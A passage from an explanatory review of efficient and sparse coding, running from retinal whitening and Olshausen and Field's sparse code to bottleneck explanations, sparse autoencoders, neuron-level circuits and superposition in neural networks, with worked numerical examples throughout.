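In natural scenes, neighbouring points usually have similar brightness, so most of the variation is in broad areas of light and dark rather than in fine detail. A noiseless retina should amplify fine detail until every scale varies equally, a process called whitening. Many retinal cells respond to the difference between a small spot and its surroundings, which can approximately whiten the image.

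Suppose a broad pattern has a strength of 10 and a fine one a strength of 1, so whitening requires amplifying the fine pattern tenfold. In bright light, noise with a strength of 0.1 grows to 1 and does little harm. In dim light, noise with a strength of 2 grows to 20, twice the strength of the amplified pattern. The best code for dim light therefore averages over an area instead of taking differences. The same cell, with the same scenes and goal, should signal local contrast by day and something closer to local brightness at night.

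Atick and Redlich found that their solution agreed with measurements of how the visual system responds at all levels of noise. In *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?* (1992), they also derived how human contrast sensitivity should change with light level and compared the results with experimental data. These are strong results for a theory built from the statistics of scenes and a few assumptions about noise. They also mean that knowing a cell's code is efficient is not enough to tell what the cell represents.

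More recent recordings fit the theory less well. In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024) tested marmoset retinas with videos that included the rapid gaze shifts of natural vision. OFF midget cells, one type of retinal output cell, removed most of the correlation between neighbouring parts of the scene, while ON parasol cells, another type, removed almost none. For some nearby pairs of parasol cells, more than 20% of the information from single cells could be redundant.

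The most strongly correlated cells were also the most reliable, so Atick and Redlich's argument about noise does not explain the correlations. Karamanlis and colleagues attribute them to how these cells combine their inputs, which makes them respond together to edges and textures. Mouse retinas gave similar results. Efficient coding therefore describes some retinal cells well and others poorly, even though the retina is the part of the visual system where the theory has been most successful.

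### Edges from natural images

Removing correlations between pairs of pixels is not enough to produce units that people can recognise. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, describes images using uncorrelated patterns. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) applied it to natural images. The resulting patterns spread across the whole image patch, and the vast majority did not resemble any known cell in the visual cortex. An edge involves many pixels at once, so pairwise correlations miss most of its structure.

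Olshausen and Field conjectured that a natural image needs only a few elements from a large set. Their model describes an image I as a sum of learned patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by an activity aᵢ. Training minimises

E = Σ [I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ),

where the first sum runs over the pixels. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a charge for activity. The constant λ sets the balance between them, and σ sets the scale of the activities. For each image, the algorithm finds the activities that minimise E. It then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce E on average over many images.

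The function S gives a lower penalty when activity is concentrated in a few units. One version is the absolute value, S(x) = |x|. With σ = 1, a single unit with an activity of 1 has a penalty of 1. Two units with activities of about 0.71 have the same total power, because their squares also add up to 1, but their combined penalty is 1.41. Two other choices of S that favour concentration gave similar results.

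Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns and trained them on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, the vast majority of the patterns looked like short pieces of edge, each with its own position, orientation and scale. They resembled the preferred stimuli of simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), but were less elongated. The learned patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells.

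The entropy of a typical unit's activity was 4.0 bits with the learned patterns and 4.6 bits with the random ones, at a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. Economical coding had thus produced recognisable features that nobody had put in. A person can look at a pattern, say what it stands for and predict what activating it adds to the picture. That comes close to legibility, though it covers only a description of small patches and not their use in any decision. (The dictionaries that researchers later learned from language models rest on much the same objective.)

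The algorithm's success depends on both the images and the sparsity penalty. In tests on artificial images built from a few pixels, a few gratings or a few short oriented patterns, it recovered the components in each case. Data that are not combinations of a few components have no comparable structure for it to find.

Penalising activity is equivalent to assuming a prior, or an expected distribution of activity, and the review *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) describes the effect of changing it. Olshausen and Field's prior has heavy tails, meaning that most activities are near zero and a few are large. A Gaussian prior gives more global patterns. Its penalty grows with the square of the activity, so in the example above it is the same for one unit as for two and doesn't favour concentrating activity in one. The reference distribution that Alemi and colleagues chose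 for their variational bottleneck is also Gaussian. Its penalty on the means, ½μ², has the same property, which gives some reason to doubt that it would produce edge-like units.

### Several codes from one bottleneck problem

Theorists use "efficient" for codes with different goals. Some versions of efficient coding preserve as much information as possible about the stimulus. Predictive coding favours whatever helps forecast what comes next, and sparse coding favours neurons that respond to specific, rare features. In the talk *Towards a unified theory of efficient, predictive, and sparse coding*, Tkačik describes a single framework, based on the information bottleneck, that includes the earlier models and extends to new cases.

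The bottleneck of Tishby and colleagues can accommodate so many codes because its user chooses which variable, Y, the message should preserve information about. Suppose the input X is everything an animal has seen so far, and the message U is the response of its neurons. If Y is the stimulus, the best response is a compact record of what the animal saw. If Y is the future stimulus, the response should drop anything that doesn't help with prediction. For a ball in flight, the record needs its positions so far, while a forecast needs only its current position and velocity. Sparse codes require further assumptions about how stimuli and responses vary.

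*Bayesian efficient coding* generalises the idea further by allowing measures of loss other than information. Two codes can both be optimal and have units that stand for entirely different things, so the claim that economical codes are meaningful is incomplete without specifying what the code preserves and what it economises on.

### When low energy gives each factor its own neuron

Theorists have worked out exactly when one kind of economy separates the factors behind a dataset, which are underlying variables such as an object's position or colour. A code is modular if each neuron depends on at most one factor. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), Whittington and colleagues proved that a linear code is modular if the factors are statistically independent and the neurons meet two biological constraints. Their firing rates cannot be negative, and they must use as little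 energy as possible, measured as the average of their squared activity.

The explanation is that a factor varies above and below its average, so a neuron that represents it needs a baseline rate high enough to keep its activity from going below zero. A neuron that combines two factors needs a baseline high enough for when both are at their lowest. Because energy depends on the square of activity, one large baseline uses more energy than two small ones.

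Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, extended the result to any finite dataset. Let s be the list of factors and z the activities of the neurons, with more neurons than factors. The code must satisfy

z = W_in s + b_in ≥ 0 and s = W_out z + b_out,

so the factors can be recovered exactly. Among such codes, the best one minimises the average of ‖z‖² plus λ times the sum of the squared weights.

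Let s̄ⱼ be factor j minus its average, with its sign chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The best code is modular if and only if the following holds for every set of weights w that combines two or more factors:

(min w·s̄)² + Σ_{j≠k} wⱼwₖ⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min s̄ⱼ)².

Each minimum is over the dataset, and the angle brackets denote an average. The first term is the squared baseline of a neuron that mixes the factors, and the right-hand side is the sum of the squared baselines of separate neurons. The middle term corrects for correlations. The value of λ does not matter.

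A simpler condition is sufficient for modularity. It holds when, in every pair of factors, each can reach its lowest value both when the other is at its highest and when the other is at its lowest. On a plot of the two factors, the data then reach every corner of a rectangle.

In the "square" dataset, two factors, s₁ and s₂, take the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often. In the "diamond" dataset, they take the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often, so one factor is extreme only when the other is at its average. The separate code has one neuron with activity s₁ + 1 and another with s₂ + 1. The mixed code has neurons with activities (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + b and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + b, where b is the smallest baseline that avoids negative values.

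A neuron's energy is its variance plus the square of its baseline b. On the square, each separate neuron uses 1 + 1 = 2, while each mixed neuron needs b = √2 and uses 1 + 2 = 3. On the diamond, each separate neuron uses ½ + 1 = 1½, while each mixed neuron needs only b = 1/√2 and uses ½ + ½ = 1.

| Dataset | Energy, separate | Energy, mixed | Information in either code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 6 | 2 bits |
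| Square, with the factors agreeing 95% of the time | 4 | 6 | 1.29 bits |
| Diamond | 3 | 2 | 2 bits |

The middle row explains the title of the paper by Dorrell and colleagues. The two factors are strongly dependent, but all four combinations of their extreme values still occur, so separate neurons use less energy. On the diamond, the factors are uncorrelated, but neurons that mix them use less energy because the factors never reach their lowest values together.

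The last column matters most for information constraints. The two codes in each row carry the same number of bits, because either can be converted into the other without loss. A limit on information alone therefore does not favor the legible code on the square or the mixed one on the diamond. This is related to the theorem that unlabelled data alone cannot identify the factors behind them. Noise can break the tie if it suits one code better than the other. The distributed bottleneck avoids the problem because the analyst separates the input features before training.

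Experiments on nonlinear networks support the distinction. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network on images with a single lit pixel to report which region the pixel was in and where it was within that region. When these two factors were independent, the hidden neurons became modular under the energy and non-negativity constraints but not without them. Removing the corner combinations from the data made the neurons increasingly mixed, while removing the diagonal combinations did not. Correlations that left the rectangle of possible combinations intact caused less mixing than removing corners did, even when the factors were equally dependent.

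Machine learning already has rough equivalents of both constraints. ReLU units cannot have negative activity, and weight decay penalises large weights. Some ordinary networks may therefore be mildly pushed to represent different factors in separate units, even without a limit on information. We don't know how strong this effect is in large models, because these experiments used small networks with known factors. Even if a code is perfectly modular, people can interpret it only if they can work out what the factors are.

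### Barlow's case against compression

Forty years after his original paper, Barlow concluded in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001) that it was right about the importance of redundancy but wrong to emphasise compression. One reason was that the two human optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, while V1 alone has about 1 billion neurons. The capacity of the representation probably grows along the way, and since the brain cannot create information about the scene, redundancy must grow too. The review *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* lists this expansion among the main criticisms of efficient coding, and adds that information is so hard to estimate that the theory's usefulness in the cortex is unclear.

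Barlow's other reason is that an animal has to estimate how often particular events occur to learn what predicts food or danger. Ten on-off neurons can give each of 1,024 events its own pattern, but each neuron is then active for 512 of them. No single neuron's activity shows how often any one event occurs, and estimates that combine several neurons are inaccurate. Barlow and a colleague calculated that, in a simple model, counting R events reliably and efficiently requires about R neurons, whereas log₂ R are enough to tell the events apart. For 1,024 events, that means about 1,024 neurons instead of ten. A researcher trying to read the ten-neuron code would have much the same trouble as the animal, because each neuron would respond to hundreds of unrelated events.

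Barlow's revised proposal was to limit the number of active neurons instead of the total number. If many neurons are available and few are active at once, each can stand for something specific, and how often it fires shows how common that thing is. The code has plenty of redundancy, but the redundancy is easy to see. This is an argument for sparse activity and against narrow layers and the shortest possible codes.

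Barlow also treated the energy used by nerve impulses as a separate reason to use few of them. Another review, *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, likewise warns against confusing information-theoretic efficiency with minimising energy. Both are called "efficient coding", but most of the evidence for readable units comes from limits on activity. Olshausen and Field penalised activity, and Whittington and Dorrell and their colleagues penalised energy use in codes that had to preserve the factors exactly.

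### Neurons that respond to combinations

Many neurons represent more than one factor. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and there is evidence that it is useful. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that responded to combinations of task variables, and linked them to correct performance on memory tasks.

Suppose an animal sees one of two pictures under one of two rules. Under the first rule it should go left for picture 1 and right for picture 2, and the second rule reverses the directions. Let s₁ = ±1 stand for the rule and s₂ = ±1 for the picture. The correct direction depends on the product s₁s₂, which no weighted sum of a rule neuron and a picture neuron can reproduce. Adding a neuron with activity s₁s₂ + 1 solves the problem, because the next stage can read the answer from it. With enough neurons that respond to different combinations,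 a simple readout can learn many tasks from the same population.

Dorrell and colleagues offer another possible reason for some mixed selectivity. When the range of one factor depends on another, a mixed code can use less energy. They apply this idea to grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, which fire at regularly spaced locations and change their pattern near rewards in some experiments but not others. A neuron may therefore be mixed because that helps with behaviour or because it saves energy, and finding a mixed neuron does not show which.

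An information limit would not push the network to remove the combination neuron, whether or not people could read it. The rule and the picture already determine the neuron's activity, so it adds no information about them, and the code still carries 2 bits. An energy limit would push the network to remove it, because its energy of 2 raises the total from 4 to 6. A later stage would then have to work out the combination itself or do without it.

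## Limit the explanation and leave the model alone

Some researchers avoid a capability penalty by training the model as usual and then limiting only the description of it. However, a short description may leave out much of what the model computes.

### Adding noise to a finished model

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, put an information bottleneck into an image classifier that had already been trained. They wanted to know which parts of a picture the classifier needs. They chose a layer where each activation still corresponds to a place in the picture, and replaced part of each activation with noise:

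Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε.

Here R is the original activation and ε is random noise with R's usual mean and spread. At λ = 1 the activation passes through unchanged, and at λ = 0 noise replaces it completely. Because the noise resembles ordinary activations, later layers still receive values in roughly their normal range.

The method keeps the classifier's weights fixed and adjusts only the values of λ, to minimise the prediction loss plus β times an upper bound on the information that gets through. Alemi and colleagues used the same kind of bound. An activation one standard deviation above its mean adds about 0.6 bits to this bound at λ = 0.5 and 3.2 bits at λ = 0.9. Summing these amounts at each position gives a heatmap in bits. In one example, the pixels on some monkeys' faces carried up to 3 bits each, while a tree carried almost none.

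Schulz and colleagues compared their heatmaps with boxes that people had drawn around the main object in 11,849 photographs. For one classifier, 62% of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the box with the method's best setting, compared with 47% for the best rival method and 17% for random scores. This is only indirect evidence that the heatmaps are faithful, since a classifier might recognise a train by its tracks, which lie outside the box. As a more direct check, they replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. Their heatmaps changed considerably, while those of two rival methods stayed similar even when a large share of the weights was random.

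Measuring in bits also guarantees that the classifier can do without a region that scores zero. But Schulz and colleagues caution that the classifier might still use that region without the added noise. In a photograph of two dogs, for example, either dog may be enough for the right answer. The bottleneck may then hide one, although the unaltered classifier uses both.

*Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) explains a model using only its inputs and outputs. One trained network, the explainer, picks a fixed number of chunks from the input, such as five words from a film review. A second, the approximator, tries to reproduce the model's answer from those chunks alone. The training objective rewards explanations that are short but sufficient. When one model mistook a negative review for a positive one, the explanation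 pointed to words such as "enjoyable" and "exciting", which makes the mistake easy to understand.

Bang and colleagues argue that there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability with this method, because the model is finished before the explainer starts to learn. They are right about the model's accuracy. But the approximator is itself a neural network and may reach the same answer in a different way, so the words that are enough for it may not be the ones the model relied on.

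In *IBCircuit*, Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) find circuits in language models by adding noise to the output of every attention head, or to every connection between components. They adjust all the noise levels together to let through as little information as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original. The components that end up with the least noise form the circuit.

One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". IBCircuit recovered the attention heads that earlier researchers had identified for this task better than its rivals did. On a second task, predicting a year later than a given one, an older method did better. Smaller circuits also matched the model less well. On the second task, every variant tested produced output far from the original model's when it kept fewer than about 45 of GPT-2's 144 heads. In a larger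 version of GPT-2, the circuits on which IBCircuit beat a rival method had between 30,000 and 70,000 connections, which is only 1% to 3% of the total but still far too many for a person to read.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

These methods show where the important information is, but not what it represents. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help with that by breaking a model's activations into parts that people can label.

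Let x be the list of d activations that a layer produces for one token. The autoencoder has a dictionary of D directions in the same space, with D usually much larger than d. Its encoder calculates how strongly each dictionary entry is active, and its decoder rebuilds the activations:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The encoder subtracts a learned baseline b, then uses each row of W_enc to compute a score for one entry. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, giving z, a list of D numbers. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction, a column of W_dec, by its number in z, sums the results and adds b back.

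In the original version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|.

This is almost the same objective that Olshausen and Field used for natural images, and the term that penalizes activity is now called the L1 penalty. Without it, a wide dictionary could copy the activations exactly without explaining anything. The main difference is that Olshausen and Field searched for the best activities for each image, while a trained encoder calculates them in one step.

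The L1 penalty shrinks the entries that should be active as well as removing those that should not. Suppose a single entry must equal 5 to reconstruct x perfectly. With λ = 1, training minimises (5 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = 4.5.

TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the k largest entries and setting the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues found that this gave a better balance between sparsity and reconstruction, and that the advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each entry and set anything below it to zero, so the number of active entries can vary between tokens.

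*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides autoencoders with these dictionaries for every layer of five Google language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Each dictionary has between about 16,000 and a million entries, and training targets 10 to 150 active entries per token. To interpret an entry, researchers look at which texts activate it and what happens when they change its value. Training limits only how many entries are active, and the objective doesn't measure whether people can label them.

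### Why counting active entries is not enough

Suppose that 32 entries are active out of 16,384. The number of ways to choose them is 16,384! / (32! × 16,352!), and the base-2 logarithm of this number is about 330. A message therefore needs 330 bits to identify the active entries. If each coefficient, the value of an active entry, takes 8 bits, the coefficients add 256 bits, for a total of 586. (Naming the entries one by one would take 14 bits each, or 448 in all, but the order doesn't matter and ignoring it saves 118.)

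The total can change a great deal while the number of active entries stays the same.

| Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits per coefficient | Bits to identify entries | Bits for coefficients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16,384 | 8 | 330 | 256 | 586 |
| 32 | 1,048,576 | 8 | 522 | 256 | 778 |
| 32 | 16,384 | 16 | 330 | 512 | 842 |
| 24 | 1,048,576 | 8 | 401 | 192 | 593 |

The last code has a quarter fewer active entries than the first but needs slightly more bits.

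These totals also treat all entries as equally likely to be active. A better code uses short messages for common events. Reporting whether an entry is active takes 1 bit per token if it is active half the time, but about 0.0015 bits on average if it is active once in 10,000 tokens. Bang and colleagues illustrate the same problem with words. "Great, great" and "great, thought-provoking" both select two words from a review, but the first repeats a word.

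The recipient also needs the dictionary. For GPT-2, whose layers have 768 activations, a dictionary of 16,384 directions contains about 12.6 million numbers, or about 100 million bits at 8 bits each. Spread over a billion tokens, this adds only 0.1 bits per token, which is small enough to ignore when measuring compression. The dictionary matters more for legibility, because a person has to learn what its entries mean before they can understand the short messages.

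### Choosing the shortest description

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing an autoencoder by its description length instead of its sparsity. They apply the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor under which the shortest of several equally accurate descriptions is best. They set a limit on the reconstruction error, train many autoencoders that meet it, and round the coefficients as coarsely as the limit allows. They then add up the entropies of all the entries and pick the autoencoder with the smallest total.

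They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. All the autoencoders had the same reconstruction error, and each coefficient took about 5 bits. Narrow dictionaries needed many active entries, so coefficients used most of the bits, and the entries looked like small fragments of digits. Very wide dictionaries had few active entries but needed many bits to identify them, and their entries resembled whole digits from the training data. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

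This result supports the idea that a well-chosen budget can favour meaningful parts, since people would probably have chosen strokes too. But the autoencoders described images, not the activations of a trained model. Handwriting is made of strokes, and nobody knows whether a language model's activations have equally natural parts. Ayonrinde and colleagues also judged the entries by looking at a sample, without testing whether people could predict their effects. They noticed that the best size was close to the size at which additional entries began to go unused, which might provide an easier way to find it, but they did not check this systematically.

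Description length also helps decide when a dictionary should have a separate entry for a combination of features. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present in 10% of tokens. A dictionary with one entry for each feature reconstructs the activations as well as a dictionary with three entries, for A alone, B alone and both together.

| How often A and B occur together | Average active, two entries | Average active, three entries | Bits, two entries | Bits, three entries |
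|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 9% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

A sparsity limit selects three entries in both cases, while description length selects them only when A and B usually occur together. The second criterion seems closer to how people form concepts, since we rarely invent a word for a chance combination. But its margin in the first case is tiny, so errors in estimating the entropies could easily reverse the choice.

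Ayonrinde and colleagues' second requirement is independent additivity. An explanation of several active entries should be roughly the sum of the explanations of each one, much as "big", "blue" and "bouncy" combine to describe a ball. Otherwise, a person would have to learn how the entries interact, and 16,384 entries form about 134 million pairs. The usual decoder meets this requirement for reconstruction because it adds directions. But the later layers of the model are not linear, so the effects of two entries on the final answer may not add up.

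### Putting the description back into the model

The most direct way to find out what a description misses is to replace one layer's activations x with the reconstruction x̂ and run the remaining layers on it.

The best-known result is from GPT-4, which is now an old model. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries on 40 billion tokens, and it reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the pretraining compute. They found that larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

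Enlarging the dictionary may never remove the error completely. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for how the error falls as the dictionary grows, and it fit much better when it included a minimum error above zero. With 32 active entries, the formula implies that even an infinitely large dictionary trained the same way would leave about 20% of the variance unexplained. This extrapolates far beyond the dictionaries they tested, but it suggests that the activations contain something other than a short list of directions. They suggest that it could be noise or another kind of structure.

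More recent measurements cover smaller models with public weights. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on models' middle layers, with 64 active entries and dictionaries four times as wide as the layer. Splicing in the reconstructions raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats per prediction across nine models, which means that the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct next token fell by 8% to 21%. These autoencoders were far smaller than the one for GPT-4, and Delisle and Tan did not convert the loss into training compute, so we can't tell from these figures whether splicing has improved since 2024.

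They also showed that the share of total variance explained, a common measure of an autoencoder's quality, can be very misleading. Language models often produce a few enormous activations, and in the models they studied, up to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. An autoencoder can therefore score well by reconstructing that direction and little else. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Across the models, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%.

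The same problem shows that a sparsity limit doesn't determine which description a researcher gets. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on GPT-2, changing only the random starting point, and ranked the entries by how much removing each one raised the loss. On average, 47 of the 50 most important entries in one autoencoder had no close match in another. TopK allows this because several entries that each point partly along the main direction can reconstruct it as well as a single entry can. Adding a small L1 penalty raised the share of matching entries from 6% to 95%, while the sparsity and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

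Delisle and Tan's solution is to remove the main direction before training and add it back afterwards. This reduced the damage from splicing by up to 44% with the same number of active entries. Some of the damage therefore comes from how researchers build autoencoders, not from sparsity. Much of the variance is still unexplained.

McDougall and colleagues address the damage more directly. After the usual training, they fine-tune some of their autoencoders with an extra penalty, the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The dictionary then learns to keep what affects the output, even if it reconstructs the activations less accurately. This should lower the loss after splicing, but a description can give the right output without matching the model's computation.

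Researchers also still report the flattering score that Gao and colleagues criticised. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_normal), where L_zero is the loss when every activation in the layer is zero. If the normal loss is 3 nats and L_zero is 13, a spliced loss of 3.2 gives a score of 98%, although the damage is within the range that Delisle and Tan measured.

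### Ordinary neurons can be just as sparse

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) shows that circuits made of neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits made of sparse autoencoder entries. Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because researchers believed that a model's own neurons were too tangled to use, and this result challenges that belief.

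They studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". To test a circuit, they fixed everything outside it at its average activation and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone preserves the full preference, and 0 means it does no better than a model with everything fixed. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness.

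Arora and colleagues closed the gap between neurons and autoencoders with two changes. Earlier comparisons had used the output of each layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately, but by that stage the layer has already mixed its neurons together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that neurons are a natural unit at this stage because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. They also used a more accurate method to estimate each neuron's contribution, which closed the remaining gap.

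In another experiment, they traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 influential neurons, from which they selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activity of five of the groups had the expected effect, but changing the "state" group did not alter the model's top answer.

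This is good evidence that the groups play the roles their names suggest, but individual neurons are harder to interpret. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their result shows that finding a small circuit doesn't require a learned dictionary, but not that individual neurons are as easy to label as dictionary entries.

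Even so, it weakens one argument for sparse autoencoders. Neurons need no extra training and have no reconstruction error, since they are part of the model. An autoencoder's error is worth accepting only if its features are easier to understand than neurons, and sparsity alone doesn't show that they are.

### What stays unexplained

Researchers can describe a model with an autoencoder without changing its predictions at all. They write the activations as

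x = x̂ + e,

where e is everything that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and they pass both parts on to the next layer. The model then works exactly as before. But e has as many numbers as the layer itself, no limit on its bits and no labels. Arora and colleagues allowed autoencoder circuits to include this error as one of their parts, following the usual practice. A circuit can therefore be small and faithful while some of its work happens in a part that nobody can read.

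The remainder is not just random noise. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier finding that a linear formula can predict much of it from the activations. The higher loss after splicing also shows that the model uses some of the information in the remainder.

This approach still has an advantage over the distributed bottleneck. It doesn't change the model's performance, so a hospital could get an explanation of its most accurate model. But if a patient's risk score depended on e, the explanation would leave out part of the reason for the score. The hospital could avoid this by running the model on x̂ alone, but it would then be using a different model, probably with worse predictions.

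## Why full performance may need representations that people cannot read

Readable descriptions of a model leave out some of the information that it uses. Researchers may only need better descriptions, or the best models may depend on representations that people cannot read. In the second case, any method that made these models readable would lower their performance. The argument for this second possibility has one disputed premise.

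### What a constraint does to the lowest loss

Let F be the set of all models that a given architecture can represent, and let C be the ones that also satisfy some constraint. Every model in C is also in F, so the lowest training loss L in C cannot be below the lowest in F:

min L(f) over C ≥ min L(f) over F.

The two sides are equal if at least one of the best models in F satisfies the constraint, so the constraint raises the lowest loss only if every best model violates it. People disagree about whether every best model violates the constraints that would make it readable.

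Even if the answer is yes, the inequality does not rule out legibility without a capability penalty. It concerns the best model that exists, which training may not find, and a constraint might steer training towards a better model than it would otherwise have reached. It also concerns loss on the training data, and a model with a higher training loss can do better on new data. Finally, some models outside C may also be legible, in which case a penalty for meeting the constraint is not a penalty for legibility.

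### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition is the main reason to think that every best-performing model violates the information constraints. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues compress a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and are trained to reconstruct x as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature's direction is a column of W. If only feature i is active, with a value of 1, then the output for feature j before the bias b and the ReLU is the dot product of their directions.

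In the pentagon, each feature's direction is 72° from its two neighbours, with an overlap of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and 144° from the other two, with an overlap of cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Without the ReLU, one active feature would cause a total squared error of 1.5 in the other four outputs. Leaving the feature out would cause an error of only 1, so superposition does not help a linear network. The ReLU sets the negative outputs to zero, which cuts the error to 2 × 0.31² ≈ 0.19.

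A negative bias can remove the remaining interference. If every direction has a squared length of 1.45 and every output has a bias of −0.45, the active feature comes out as 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours as 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45 ≈ 0. Two dimensions can therefore represent five on-off features perfectly, as long as only one is active at a time.

The network makes errors when two features that are not neighbours are active together. Each partly cancels the other, and both outputs fall to zero, so the network misses both features. The feature between them is absent, but it receives interference from both sides and its output is 0.45, so the network wrongly detects it.

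Interference is therefore tolerable when features rarely occur together. The table gives the expected squared error summed over all five features, assuming they are independent, equally important and either 0 or 1. In the first arrangement, two features each have their own dimension, and the network outputs the average value of each of the other three.

| How often each feature is present | Two features kept | Four features in opposed pairs | Five features as a pentagon |
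|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **0.75** | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 0.48 | **0.32** | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.13 | **0.11** |
| 1% | 0.0297 | 0.0103 | **0.0013** |

The best arrangement changes in the same order as in the trained networks, although the features in those networks varied in strength and importance. When each feature is present 1% of the time, reserving each dimension for one feature leaves 23 times as much error as the pentagon does. All of that error comes from the three features left without a dimension.

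Elhage and colleagues eliminated superposition from their toy networks by penalising activity in the compressed layer, but this raised the loss. They expected the increase to be large in language models, where many features are extremely rare. Such a model may store facts about a person whose name makes up less than one in a million tokens, and it can hardly have a separate neuron for each such person.

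If the width is fixed and features are rare, limiting a model to one feature per dimension reduces its capability. This does not show that people cannot read the best models. Neither of the pentagon's two activations means anything alone, but anyone who knows the five directions can usually work out which feature is active. Sparse autoencoders are used to look for such directions. The trade-off between capability and interpretability would be unavoidable only if people could not find these directions, or could not understand them once found.

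### Computing with overlapping features

The pentagon network only has to reproduce its input. *Compressed Computation* (2025) criticizes the early toy models for this largely trivial computation. A language model also has to combine features, and interference can introduce errors into each new result.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied how many neurons a network needs to compute features in superposition. In their main problem, each output feature is the AND of two on-off inputs, so it should be active only when both inputs are. They proved that computing m′ of these features requires at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, and they constructed a network that needs only about √m′ log m′. It follows that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, whereas the number they can represent may grow exponentially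 with n.

A counting argument gives the lower bound. Suppose a network has to compute 1,000 ANDs, chosen from all the pairs of 1,000 inputs. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so it takes about 18.9 bits to specify one and 18,900 bits to specify the whole list. The architecture is the same for every list, so the parameters must contain this information. At 8 bits per parameter, most lists need at least about 2,400 parameters whatever the design, which is the number of weights in a single layer with 49 inputs and 49 neurons.

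A network with one neuron for each AND is easy to understand, and we can describe it by naming the two inputs to each neuron. By the same arithmetic, that takes about 20 bits per neuron, or 20,000 bits in total, which is close to the minimum. Adler and Shavit note that their bound on parameters holds whether or not the network uses superposition. In this problem, then, superposition greatly reduces the number of neurons but hardly reduces the information needed, so a limit on the bits in the weights would not rule out the readable network.

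These results depend on the strong assumptions that features are either on or off and that only a few are active at once. The resources the construction needs grow exponentially with the number of active features. The conversion from parameters to neurons also assumes square layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter. The small network in *Compressed Computation*, trained with plenty of parameters on a version of the AND problem, did not approach the theoretical limits, and real networks may not either.

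*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) provides evidence from actual language models. It first describes toy networks much like the earlier ones, but with features of different frequencies and a setting that controlled the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the loss came mostly from features the network left out. With a lot, the network represented every feature, and the loss came from overlaps between the features' directions. The average squared overlap between many directions in m dimensions is about 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halved the loss. Among networks of equal width, those with more superposition had a lower loss.

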